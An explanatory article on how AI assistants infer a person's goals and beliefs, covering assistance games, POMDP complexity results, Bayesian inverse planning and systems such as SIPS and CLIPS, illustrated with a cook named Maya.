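# How AI assistants can model a person's goals and beliefs when a full model is too costly

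## What would a complete model of the person contain, and why can it not be computed?

A partner model is an assistant's representation of the goals and beliefs of the person it helps. Cognitive scientists build such models to explain how people infer one another's intentions from behaviour, and engineers build them so that machines can help without full instructions. Both largely use the same probabilistic approach. The assistant starts with a range of hypotheses about what the person wants and believes, observes what the person does, and assigns more probability to the hypotheses that would explain those actions. In principle, this determines what the assistant should conclude from any behaviour, but nobody can carry out the calculation except in very small worlds. To simplify the calculation, systems for larger worlds track only the person's current goals, model only the part of the world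 that the task involves, and revise both when the task changes.

### Maya's kitchen

Maya is cooking dinner with the help of a household robot assistant that can fetch things, chop, stir and talk. She has not said what she is making. One of her guests is allergic to nuts. She believes there is cream in the fridge, but there is none. Halfway through, she leaves the stove and starts packing lunches for the next day.

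Suppose an assistant has watched a cook melt butter, stir in flour and walk to the fridge, which has milk but no cream. If the assistant assumes she knows what is in the fridge, it will infer that she is probably making a dish that needs something in there, such as a white sauce made with milk. If it allows that she may be mistaken, she could also be making a dish with cream, and then the most useful thing the assistant can do is tell her that the cream has run out. The assistant therefore has to infer her beliefs and goals together, because its conclusion about each depends on its conclusion about the other.

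A *goal* is a condition the person wants to bring about, such as having mushroom soup on the table by eight, and any state of the world either meets it or does not. A goal is *active* while the person is pursuing it, so the lunches are only something Maya may get round to until she starts on them. A *standing constraint* is something she wants respected throughout, whether or not anyone mentions it, such as the guest's allergy. A *belief* is what she takes to be true of the world, possibly wrongly and with some degree of confidence. A complete partner model would assign a probability to every combination of goals, constraints and beliefs she might have. Because her beliefs may be wrong, it would also have to track the actual state of the kitchen separately.

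### From decision processes to assistance games

The standard formal description of an agent acting step by step is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

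In an MDP the agent always sees the state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, it receives only observations that depend on the state, so it has to act on the whole history of those observations or, equivalently, on a probability distribution over states. Maya faces a POMDP because she can't see inside the closed fridge, and the assistant faces one because it can't directly observe Maya's goals and beliefs.

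An assistance game brings the two of them together. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a game in which a person H and an assistant R act in one shared world and receive one shared reward, which depends on parameters θ that only the person knows. For Maya, θ would encode the dish and the allergy. The person's policy gives a probability for each of her actions given the state and θ. The assistant's policy can use only the history of states and actions so far. The two policies are jointly worth

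$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right],$$

the expected sum of rewards over T steps, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in the formula rewards the assistant for looking helpful. It does well only if the dinner Maya actually wanted comes out well.

Fern and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014 as "hidden-goal MDPs", and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". According to Laidlaw and colleagues, experiments for years afterwards used small two-dimensional grids with around ten or fewer possible values of θ. Their own system, which learns to assist in a Minecraft building game, works with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values.

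A game with two open policies is hard to solve, because the best way for the assistant to interpret Maya's actions depends on how she chooses them, and she might choose them differently if she knew how the assistant would interpret them. The usual solution is to fix a model of her behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that the game then becomes a POMDP for a single agent, the *assistance POMDP*. Its hidden state includes θ, and it treats Maya's actions as events in the environment with probabilities given by the fixed model, so each action carries information about θ. A planner can then, in principle, calculate the value of waiting to see which pan she takes down, since what the assistant learns improves what it does next.

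In this formulation, the person's policy takes the true state as its input, so the modeled Maya knows what is in her fridge and never goes to it for cream that isn't there. The model can represent her mistake only if the hidden part of the state includes her belief as well as her goal, and her actions depend on that belief.

### The joint posterior

Inverse planning is the method of inferring goals by asking which of them would make the observed actions sensible plans. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe set it out in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009): assume that people plan approximately rationally given their beliefs, then use Bayes' rule to run that assumption backwards, from actions to the mental states behind them. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, write down a version in which the goal,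 the beliefs and the state of the world are all unknown. Let g be the goal, s the state, b the person's belief, a her actions and o what the observer sees. Multiplied out into its factors, the posterior is

$$P(g, b_{0:T}, s_{0:T} \mid a_{1:T}, o_{0:T}) \;\propto\; P(g)\,P(s_0)\,P(b_0 \mid s_0)\,P(o_0 \mid s_0)\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\,P(b_t \mid s_t, b_{t-1})\,P(a_t \mid b_t, g)\,P(o_t \mid s_t).$$

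No action precedes the first step, so $a_0$ is empty. The terms before the product represent the assistant's starting assumptions about how common each dish is, what the kitchen probably contains, what Maya probably thinks it contains, and how well each of those possibilities fits the assistant's first observation. The terms inside the product describe each step, in which the world changes, Maya updates her belief from what she sees, she acts on her belief and her goal, and the assistant observes again. When she opens the fridge and finds no cream, the term for her belief update removes the hypotheses in which she still thinks the cream is there, but her earlier walk to the fridge still counts as evidence that she once thought so.

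The most important term is $P(a_t \mid b_t, g)$, the probability of Maya's action given her belief and goal. Ying and colleagues model an agent like Maya as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she chooses better actions more often, and a parameter β sets how reliably she does so. The probability of action a is proportional to $\exp(-\beta \hat{Q}_g(b,a))$, where $\hat{Q}_g(b,a)$ estimates how much effort it will still take to reach the goal after action a. When β is zero she acts at random, and when β is large she hardly ever takes a step that leads away from the goal.

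### Counting the hypotheses

The problem is large even in a modest version of the kitchen, with 20 candidate dishes and 12 yes-or-no facts, such as whether there is cream, the oven is on or the walnuts are open. These facts give 2¹² = 4,096 possible states.

Maya's belief is a probability distribution over those states, and there are infinitely many distributions, so the assistant needs a coarser set. Ying and colleagues make one by distributing k particles, each carrying an equal share of the probability, over n states. Because several particles can share a state, there are C(n+k−1, k) ways to do this. They use k = 3, so Maya can give any possibility a probability of only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. For 4,096 states this still yields C(4098, 3), or about 1.1 × 10¹⁰, beliefs. Multiplying by the 4,096 possible actual states of the kitchen and the 20 dishes gives about 9.4 × 10¹⁴ combinations of goal,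 state and belief. With ten particles, the number of beliefs alone would be about 3.7 × 10²⁹.

Ying and colleagues did compute their posterior exactly, by listing every hypothesis. Their scenarios, in which a player searches a maze for keys to reach one of four gems, had between 120 and 5,940 hypotheses. The lower total comes from four goals and three possible starting states, and the upper from four goals and nine starting states. (The paper also prints the upper figure as 5,490, but 4 × 9 × 165 is 5,940.) The computation took about 0.1 seconds per observed action in the smallest scenarios and up to 20 seconds in the largest. If the time per hypothesis stayed the same, the computation for Maya's kitchen would take between 25,000 and 100,000 years per action.

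The assistant can see much of the kitchen for itself, but the full model would take too long to compute even if it could see all 12 facts. It would no longer need to consider 4,096 states, but it would still need to consider every belief Maya might hold, because she may be wrong about things the assistant can plainly see, such as the missing cream. Twenty dishes times 1.1 × 10¹⁰ beliefs leaves about 2.3 × 10¹¹ hypotheses, which would take at least six years per action at the same speed.

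### Where the cost comes from

An assistant can easily score each of 20 dishes against what Maya has done and compare the scores. The computation grows quickly when goals combine. If dinner has three courses with 20 options each, there are 8,000 possible menus, and if she might be making any selection from the 20 dishes, there are more than a million possibilities. Including her lunches and whatever else she means to get done that evening multiplies the total again.

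Evaluating each hypothesis also involves a planning problem. To estimate how likely Maya is to take down the large pan, given some goal and belief, the assistant has to work out how well that move would serve her compared with her other moves. She is uncertain too, so strictly speaking this planning problem is itself a POMDP. Ying and colleagues avoid solving it by computing the cost of reaching the goal from each state as though the person knew the state, then averaging those costs by how likely she thinks each state is. They also store the results so that different beliefs can share them. In the kitchen, this would still leave 81,920 pairs of goal and state to plan for, far fewer than 10¹⁴ separate problems, but the assistant would have just as many hypotheses to weigh.

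People also act on what they think others believe. Maya might hold up the empty cream carton because she thinks the assistant doesn't know the cream has run out. To understand why she does this, the assistant has to model her beliefs about its own beliefs. A graded belief about which of the 1.1 × 10¹⁰ first-order beliefs another mind holds, represented with the same coarse three-particle method, has about 2.5 × 10²⁹ possible forms. In one formal treatment, a logic of how information changes what agents believe about one another, updating such nested beliefs is intractable in general, and limiting the depth of nesting does not remove the difficulty. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the person in their game responds only to the state and her goal, not to the history.

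Even with a perfect posterior, the assistant would still have to decide what to do. It could fetch the soup bowls now, ask Maya what she is making, or wait for one more clue. The value of waiting depends on what it might see next and what it would do in each case, and each of those later choices depends on the ones after it, until the end of the evening. If each step can bring any of five observations, ten steps give nearly ten million possible histories, and an optimal policy has to choose the best action for every one.

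### What the hardness results establish

A large number of cases suggests that a problem is intractable, but a clever algorithm can sometimes avoid checking them all. Complexity theory addresses whether such an algorithm exists by studying how the time needed to solve a problem grows, in the worst case, with the size of its description. Polynomial growth, such as n², counts as tractable, and exponential growth does not. *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) gives an example in which an input of size 50 takes 25 milliseconds if time grows as n² and 130,312 days if it grows as 2ⁿ.

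*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) gives the basic results on choosing actions. When the agent sees the state, it can find an optimal policy in polynomial time. When it has only partial observations and the process runs for a fixed, finite number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete. This means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that contains all the NP-complete problems and probably much harder ones. The paper also shows that, even after unlimited computation in advance, the assistant most likely has no efficient way to carry out an optimal policy step by step. This is likely rather than certain because nobody has proved that PSPACE contains problems without polynomial-time solutions, though nearly everyone expects it does.

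Madani and colleagues reached a stronger negative result in 1999, with a journal version in 2003. As *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* summarises it, whether a POMDP has a good enough policy is undecidable under all the main ways of adding up rewards, so no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case. The finite-horizon problem is in PSPACE and therefore decidable, so the undecidability must come from processes with no fixed end. The theorem does not apply to a task with a fixed end, such as dinner, but it rules out a general exact method for an assistant that stays in the house for years. If later rewards count for less, that assistant can still ignore everything past a distant horizon and bound the reward it loses.

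The polynomial-time result for fully observed problems is also limited, because the time is polynomial in the number of states, while a person describing a kitchen lists facts. Twelve true-or-false facts make 4,096 states, and 40 make about a trillion. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2000) proves, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that finding an optimal policy takes more than polynomial time for some very compact descriptions of this sort. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* proves that restricting a POMDP to policies with a short description lowers the difficulty from PSPACE to NP^PP, for which no polynomial-time method is known either.

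The theorems show that no exact solver is practical for all POMDPs, but the POMDP for a particular kitchen could still be easy to solve. An assistance POMDP is a special case because part of its hidden state, Maya's goal, may stay the same for an hour at a time.

In *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (2013), Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues analysed Baker and colleagues' inverse-planning model, in which an observer sees states and actions and must find the most probable assignment of goals. Without restrictions, this problem is intractable (NP-hard). The model assumes that the person being observed has no false beliefs, so an assistant that must also infer beliefs has a harder task.

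### Which restrictions help

When inputs can take any form, most kinds of approximate Bayesian inference are as intractable as exact inference. Sampling a few hypotheses, or settling for a good one, comes with no general guarantee unless the problem has some structure that makes a good answer easy to find, so it is important to identify that structure.

Blokpoel and colleagues tested whether the problem becomes manageable when particular features of it are kept small. An algorithm that takes exponential time in a feature can still be manageable if that feature never exceeds four or five and the algorithm takes only polynomial time in everything else. Zeppi and Blokpoel restate the findings for five features: the number of actions observed, the number of options for each action, the number of separate goals, the number of options for each goal, and how far the best explanation falls short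 of certainty.

| Features held small | Is goal inference tractable? |
|---|---|
| Actions observed, options per action, number of goals | No |
| Actions observed, options per action, options per goal | No |
| Number of goals, options per goal | Yes |
| Uncertainty about the best explanation, options per goal | Yes |

In the kitchen, the number of goals is the number of things Maya is doing at once (a main course, a dessert, the lunches), and the options per goal are the dishes that each might turn out to be. Counterintuitively, a short clip of simple behaviour is no easier to interpret in principle than a long one if the person may be doing many things or if there are many options per goal. Limiting both numbers makes the problem easier, but limiting only one generally does not. The exception is that a short list of options per goal is enough when Maya's behaviour makes one explanation far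 more likely than the rest.

Every known route to tractability needs a short list of options per goal, and something has to draw up that list. Zeppi and Blokpoel point out that if a separate process picks the relevant goals out of all possible ones, it has to solve the problem of relevance, which philosophers and computer scientists have long found about as hard as the inference the process is supposed to simplify. They asked whether culture might supply a short list for people by making behaviour more uniform, but found no known cultural mechanism that shortens this particular list. An assistant's list may come from a recipe book, a designer or a learned guess, and the guarantee then holds only if the true goal is on the list.

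### What an efficient learner can guarantee

The results so far concern an assistant that reasons about one person whose behaviour it can already predict. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) instead covers the case where both partners learn, and contains what are presented as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. The class of games is narrow. Each game has T separate rounds. In each round, the person sees her current preference θ and takes one action. The assistant sees the action but not θ, and responds with one action. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. The preferences may change from round to round in any pattern, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins.

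The algorithms are judged by *assistance regret*. This is a factor α times the total reward that the best pair of fixed policies, one for each partner, would have earned over all T rounds, minus the reward the partners actually earned. If the regret grows more slowly than T, the partners' average reward is, in the long run, at least a fraction α of the best fixed pair's average. The algorithms achieve this for α = 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, in time polynomial in T, the number of preferences and the numbers of actions.

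Searching through the policy pairs directly is impractical because 20 preferences, five actions for the person and ten for the assistant already allow about 9.5 × 10¹⁸ of them. The proof avoids this search by treating the assistant's policy as a list in which each entry pairs an action the person might take with the assistant's response. A person who knows the list will pick the entry that best suits her preference, so the list is worth as much to her as its best entry. A new entry therefore adds less when the list is already good. Functions with this kind of diminishing returns are called submodular, and fast algorithms can get within a factor of 1 − 1/e of their maximum.

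The partners still have to coordinate without a common controller. On the person's side, the algorithm computes a good joint scheme from her past preferences and plays her half of it. The assistant keeps a separate learner for each action she can take and updates it from the rewards that follow. Their combined regret is then at most the regret of the joint scheme, plus the regret added while the assistant catches up after each change of scheme, plus a small term for chance. So the person should change her signals rarely and the assistant should adapt to changes fast. Over T rounds, regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as the square root of T if the two agree beforehand on a code she can use to announce a new scheme. Cutting the average regret per round to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as many rounds with the code and about 10,000 times as many without it.

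No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63 per cent of the best possible result unless RP, the class of problems with fast randomised algorithms of a certain kind, equals NP, which is widely believed to be false. Suppose Maya can give only a few signals, and for each one the assistant lays out a tray of ingredients that suits only some dishes. Maya signals which tray she needs. Choosing the trays that together suit the most dishes is the maximum coverage problem, for which Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing any fraction of the optimum above 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) is NP-hard. The hard part is agreeing on the signals. Once they have agreed, neither is uncertain about how the other will behave. If Maya's signals were fixed in advance, the assistant could work out its best responses in polynomial time, so a fixed model of the person does remove the difficulty in one-shot games.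 In a game of many steps, the assistant would still have to solve a POMDP.

The guarantee requires the assistant to see the reward after every round, as if Maya scored each dinner. It also requires Maya to follow the algorithm that the theorem assigns to her, which real cooks will not do, and her preferences must not respond to the play. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that when an opponent picks each new preference after studying the partners' past choices, there are games in which every learning algorithm suffers regret proportional to T. That is a worst case, and a person who changes her mind because the soup is already on the stove is not an opponent, but the guarantee does not cover her either. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the extension to long interactions under a single preference, such as Maya's dinner, where she holds one goal through dozens of actions, each of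 which changes the kitchen.

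## How can goals be inferred cheaply when the candidates are known in advance?

Suppose a designer has given the assistant a list of 20 dishes Maya might be making, and her beliefs about her kitchen are all correct, so only her goal is unknown. The assistant still has to work out how sensible each of her moves would be for each dish, and choose how to help before it is sure of her goal. Both tasks can take a lot of computation, even with a list this short.

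### One update by hand

In inverse planning, the assistant starts with a probability for each dish. For each dish, it estimates how much work every move open to Maya would involve, counting the move itself and everything left to do afterwards. It turns those estimates into a probability for each move given that dish. It then multiplies each dish's probability by the probability of the move she made, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. When she moves again, it repeats the calculation from the new state.

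The step from costs to probabilities is the Boltzmann formula again, this time with its normalising term, and with the state s in place of Maya's belief because she is right about the kitchen:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(-\beta\, Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(-\beta\, Q_g(s,a'))}$$

$Q_g(s,a)$ is the cost just described, and the sum runs over all the actions she could take.

Suppose Maya is making either pasta or bread, the assistant thinks them equally likely, and β is 1. If she is making pasta, going first to the fridge costs 5 and going first to the pantry costs 7. If she is making bread, the fridge costs 8 and the pantry 6. She would then go to the fridge with probability $e^{-5}/(e^{-5}+e^{-7})$, or about 0.88, if she were making pasta, and with probability $e^{-8}/(e^{-8}+e^{-6})$, or about 0.12, if she were making bread. When Maya goes to the fridge, the assistant's probability that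 she is making pasta rises from 0.5 to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.12), or about 0.88.

The result depends only on how much the work differs between ways of starting the same dish. If bread took 100 units more work whichever way she began, the answer would be the same, because a long recipe is no less likely than a short one until she does something that suits the short one better. The choice of β matters much more. The same walk to the fridge moves the assistant's probability to only 0.55 with β at 0.1, but to more than 0.99 with β at 3. An assistant that sets β too high overrates Maya's reliability and will draw firm conclusions from a careless step.

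The arithmetic is quick. Most of the computation goes into the planning needed to find the four costs, which all change once Maya opens the fridge. The usual method, value iteration, computes the cost of reaching a goal from every state by repeatedly updating each state's value from those of its neighbours. The assistant has to do this for every goal on the list before Maya makes her first move.

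### Helping before the goal is certain

Fern and Tadepalli (2010) showed that, in the worst case, an assistance POMDP is no easier than other POMDPs, even though the hidden goal never changes during the task. Choosing the assistant's best actions is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a predictable effect on the world, a condition under which ordinary POMDPs are only NP-complete. The proof depends on a person whose actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Cooks usually reveal their goals much earlier, and an assistant can exploit that.

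The practical methods are older than the proof, and older than the 2014 date that Laidlaw and colleagues give for the formulation. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, presented an "assistant POMDP" at a conference in 2006, and Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) expanded the work into a journal article with the same title. Their assistant updates its goal probabilities as above, then chooses its own action with a short-sighted rule. For each goal, it computes the cost $Q_g(s,a)$ of taking action a and then helping in the best way, as though it knew the goal. It averages those costs by how probable each goal is now, and takes the action with the lowest average:

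$$H(s,a) = \sum_g P(g)\, Q_g(s,a)$$

Say Maya has reached the fridge. If the assistant waits, she has 4 units of work left for pasta or 7 for bread. If it puts a large pot of water on to boil, she has 2 left for pasta but 10 for bread, because the pot is in her way when she wants to knead. When pasta and bread are equally likely, her expected remaining work is 5.5 units if the assistant waits and 6 if it boils water, so it waits. When the probability of pasta is 0.88, those figures are about 4.4 and 3, so it boils water. Boiling water is the better choice when the probability of pasta is above 0.6.

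This rule assumes that the goal will become clear after one more step, so it assigns no value to gathering information. An assistant that follows it will never ask Maya a question, because asking takes time and doesn't advance the cooking. Fern and colleagues accept this limitation because watching her for another minute takes no extra effort and usually makes her goal clear.

The rule still requires the assistant to solve a planning problem for every goal. Using *rollouts* needs less computation. The assistant imagines taking one action, simulates Maya finishing each dish alone, and averages the costs of those simulated runs. This estimate ignores any help the assistant might give later. The assistant can also keep a fixed default model of Maya, so that it doesn't have to solve the planning problems again each time it learns something about her habits.

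Fern and colleagues tested both shortcuts on 12 computer science graduate students in two computer games. In the first, players crossed a grid of 49 squares to collect wood, food or gold, and had to open a door to enter each new square. The assistant, which didn't know the player's goal, could open one door before each move. With rollouts, players took 339 actions on tasks that would have taken a perfect player 750 without help, an average saving of 55 per cent. With the default model, they took 435 instead of 882, an average saving of 51 per cent. An assistant opening doors at random would have saved about 25 per cent, and one that knew the goal would have saved 78 per cent.

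The second game was set in a kitchen with seven recipes and six ingredients on two shelves. The assistant could fetch, mix and heat, but only the player could pour things into the bowl or put them back. Savings fell to about 40 per cent. Most of the recipes shared ingredients, so the players' early moves revealed less about their goals. Fetching the wrong thing also gave the player extra work, so the assistant often waited.

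The baseline in both games is a computed best performance, since nobody measured how the students would have done alone. Real players waste moves, so the true savings may have been larger. The experimenters also assigned the goals. In earlier informal trials, players who picked their own goals sometimes changed them halfway through, which the method can't handle.

In the door game with simulated players, looking further ahead with a three-step search raised the savings from 54 to 62 per cent but increased the computing time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds.

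Fern and colleagues also proved a guarantee for short-sighted help, in a restricted setting where wrong help does no harm and the person always takes help that suits her. Suppose that before each of Maya's moves, the assistant sets out the utensil that suits the largest share of the dishes still possible, weighted by probability. If she reaches for something else, that rules out every dish the assistant's utensil suited and every dish her own choice doesn't suit. At most half the probability can remain. If the assistant's utensil suited at least half, those dishes are gone. If it suited less than half, so does her choice, because the assistant had picked the utensil with the largest share. With 20 equally likely dishes, the assistant can be wrong at most four times however long the dinner takes, because a fifth halving would leave less than the one-twentieth that the true dish started with.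 With 1,000 dishes, it can be wrong at most nine times.

The guarantee holds only if the assistant knows accurately which actions suit which dish. If Maya absent-mindedly ignores the right pan, the assistant rules out the dish she is cooking. The Boltzmann formula handles such mistakes better because it gives them a low probability rather than zero. Fern and colleagues use it in their games as a starting assumption about the person, weighted as if it were a certain number of past observations, and add the person's real choices after each task. A player who always takes the left-hand route gradually becomes predictable, even though the right-hand route is just as short.

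### Planning only as far as the person does

The grid game has 245 states, few enough to solve completely for every goal. In larger worlds, neither the assistant nor the person can do this. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses the person's limit to reduce the assistant's planning. If Maya plans only the next few steps before taking them, the assistant also needs to plan only a few steps to predict her.

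They model the person as a planner with a limited search budget. The planner looks for a route to the goal by exploring one possible state after another, favouring those where the distance covered so far plus a rough estimate of the distance remaining is low. It chooses states probabilistically, so it sometimes explores less promising ones. It stops after a random number of states, which averages 38 with the settings used in the main experiments, and carries out the partial plan it has found. It searches again only when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

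Zhi-Xuan and colleagues infer goals from this model with a particle filter, an algorithm that keeps a limited set of weighted hypotheses in place of the full posterior. Their version is called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). Each particle pairs a goal, such as making mushroom soup, with a partial plan for reaching it, such as getting the butter, then the mushrooms, then the large pan. When Maya acts, the assistant multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of what it observes, given that particle's plan. If she gets the butter, the particles whose plans predicted this keep their weight, and the others lose most of theirs. The assistant then extends only the plans that have run out or no longer fit.

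After a few steps, a handful of particles may hold nearly all the weight. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$ for weights that sum to one. It equals the number of particles when all weights are equal, and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. When it drops below a threshold, the algorithm draws a new set of particles in proportion to their weights, which copies the heavy ones and discards the light ones. This can eliminate every particle for a goal that later turns out to be the right one. SIPS therefore has an optional "rejuvenation" step, which proposes either replacing a particle's goal with one that looks close to the current state, or replanning from the point where the particle's plan and the person's behaviour diverged.

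The number of states explored is at most roughly the number of goals × particles per goal × search budget × steps observed. For 20 dishes, 10 particles each, an average budget of 38 and 60 steps, that is 456,000 states, but the real figure should be far lower because most plans last for several steps. The size of the world isn't a factor in this product, but it has an indirect effect because a short search in a huge world finds sensible moves only if the rough estimate of distance is good.

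Modeling people as limited planners also helps explain their failures. Suppose Maya is making a pie and uses the last butter to fry the onions, forgetting that the pastry needs it. The pie is now impossible, so its remaining cost is infinite, and the Boltzmann formula gives her action a probability of zero if her goal was the pie. An assistant that computes costs exactly would therefore rule out the pie just when she needs someone to go out for butter. A planner with a small search budget might well fry the onions, because its search could end before it reached the pastry. SIPS models Maya as this kind of planner, so it can keep the pie as a likely goal.

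Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which uses value iteration and the Boltzmann formula. The four test tasks were driving a taxi passenger to a destination, collecting keys to reach a gem, stacking lettered blocks to spell a word, and attacking computer servers. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when given three quarters of the behaviour, and its average computing time per step.

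| Task | Goals | States | True goal first: SIPS | True goal first: value iteration | Seconds per step: SIPS | Seconds per step: value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 67% | 92% | 2.55 | 0.16 |
| Keys and gems | 3 | about 10⁵ | 74% | 33% | 0.86 | 154 |
| Block words | 5 | about 10⁵ | 91% | 56% | 4.15 | 63.6 |
| Server attacks | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 87% | 5% | 28.0 | 1,069 |

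In the taxi world, which is small enough to solve completely, value iteration was faster and more accurate than SIPS. In the keys and server tasks it scored 33 and 5 per cent, the same as guessing, because it reached its limit of 250,000 updates before it had usable estimates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore added a stronger version that concentrated its updates on states the person was going to visit, which no real assistant could know in advance. Three-quarters of the way through the sequences, that version beat SIPS in all four tasks and scored 100 per cent on the server attacks, though SIPS was ahead earlier in the taxi, keys and block-word sequences.

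SIPS matched people's guesses more closely than its rivals did. Eight volunteers watched ten sequences from the keys game, six of them with detours or failures, and their average judgments correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with the stronger rival. When the player in one sequence picked up a key and then turned back for another, the volunteers and SIPS both revised their estimates of the goal. The rival's estimate did not change, because the Boltzmann formula allows for random missteps and so makes undoing an earlier move fairly likely.

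Eight is a small sample, and much of the behaviour in the accuracy tests came from the same computer planner that SIPS assumes. With behaviour from five real people, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79 per cent of the time in the keys game and 73 per cent in the block game. When a simulated player judged distances in the block game by a cruder rule than SIPS assumed, accuracy fell from 87 to 43 per cent, partly because that player behaved so erratically that its goal would have been hard to infer by any method.

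### Adding what the person says

Maya also talks, often vaguely. "Can you pass me the red one?" could mean a pepper or a pan, depending on what she is doing. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to instructions with a system called CLIPS. It models the person as making a joint plan for both partners, carrying out her own part, and sometimes saying part of the plan aloud.

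CLIPS interprets an instruction in steps. For each possible goal, it runs the joint plan forward and picks out the actions worth mentioning, such as handing over a key. Any small subset of these actions could be the command the person has in mind. A language model, given a few examples of commands and matching sentences, then supplies the probability that someone with a given command in mind would use the words the assistant heard, without having to guess the goal. CLIPS sums over the possible commands to get the probability of the sentence for each goal, then multiplies the goal's weight by it, just as it does with the probability of an action.

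In the earlier example, Maya has gone to the fridge and the odds are about 7.4 to 1 for pasta over bread. She then says, "Could you get me the big bowl?" If someone baking bread is ten times as likely to say this as someone making pasta, the odds for pasta fall to 0.74 to 1, a probability of about 0.42. The assistant is unsure again, but it can safely fetch the bowl.

Because the joint plan assigns actions to the assistant as well as to Maya, the assistant could mistakenly treat its own behaviour as evidence about her goal. Suppose that at each step the assistant peels potatoes with probability 0.9 in the joint plan for a roast, and stands still with probability 0.9 in the joint plan for toast. The assistant has stood still for two steps because it didn't know what to do. If it counts that as evidence, each idle step multiplies the odds for toast by nine. Starting from even odds, it is now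 about 99 per cent sure that she wants toast and needs no help, so it keeps standing still.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this by treating the assistant's actions as interventions, in the sense of Judea Pearl's theory of causation. The assistant chose those actions under its own policy, so they aren't evidence of what Maya wants. The assistant updates only on the probability of her actions and words. Its actions still change the kitchen, and if she responds to those changes, her response counts as evidence. A third person watching them should use both partners' actions, because neither partner's actions are interventions to that observer. Fern and colleagues had also updated only on the person's actions, for the simpler reason that the assistant can't affect her goal.

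CLIPS chooses its own actions with the same averaging rule as Fern and colleagues. The experiments used 30 problems from a two-player version of the keys game, with four possible gems, and 25 from VirtualHome, a simulated household with 6 to 12 possible tasks. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant must infer that she wants three of each.

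In the keys game, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 when it used both the instruction and the person's actions. The average was 0.55 with the instruction alone and 0.31 with the actions alone, little better than the 0.25 from guessing at random among four gems. In VirtualHome, the averages were 0.63 with both, 0.37 with the instruction alone and 0.25 with the actions alone. Combining the two sources helped this much because the problems were designed to include ambiguous instructions that the person's behaviour could clarify. One hundred people recruited online also judged the keys problems. They gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67, and their goal judgments correlated at 0.93 with those of CLIPS. Assistants that lacked one source of evidence, or took instructions literally, needed plans 1.26 to 1.68 times as long.

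GPT-4V, a vision-language model from 2023, assigned the true goal a probability of 0.29 when given the instruction and the last frame of each scene. The model is too old for this score to indicate how well current models would do, and it had less information than the human judges, who saw the whole scene in motion. The tests of assistance used a simulated partner who followed the joint plan unless the assistant had clearly departed from it, so they don't show how well CLIPS would help a person who never had a joint plan in mind.

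### Longer lists, and the limits of any list

CLIPS didn't need a particle filter in these experiments because the lists of goals were short enough to check every one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that this becomes infeasible as the number of possible goals, plans and commands grows, and they suggest returning to particle methods in those cases. In 2020, SIPS needed 375 seconds of preparation for 20 goals in the server task and another 6.6 seconds for each step. Zhi-Xuan's May 2025 doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, reports that SIPS ran faster than real time and handled hundreds of possible goals. The thesis also applies inverse planning to agents that infer social norms from how others behave. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have used the approach to interpret statements about what people believe. Zhi-Xuan presented the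 wider programme in a February 2026 seminar talk, *Engineering Rational Cooperative AI via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*.

A list of hundreds of goals would cover Maya's 20 dishes but not her 8,000 possible three-course menus. The work also still grows in proportion to the length of the list.

Someone also has to write the list of possible goals. Fern and colleagues assume the assistant is given this list, and say they don't see how it could learn the possible goals from observation, since goals, unlike actions, are never directly visible. They add that a designer can often list enough goals for the assistant to be useful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name the finite list as the first limitation of SIPS. The probabilities of the listed goals always sum to one, so if Maya is making risotto and it isn't on the list, the assistant will divide its confidence among dishes she isn't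 making. Rejuvenation can bring back a goal the filter discarded, but only if it was on the list. Proposing new goals during the task takes a different kind of method.

All three systems also assume that the person has one goal from start to finish. When Maya leaves the stove and starts slicing bread for tomorrow's lunches, each will try to explain the bread as a step towards dinner.

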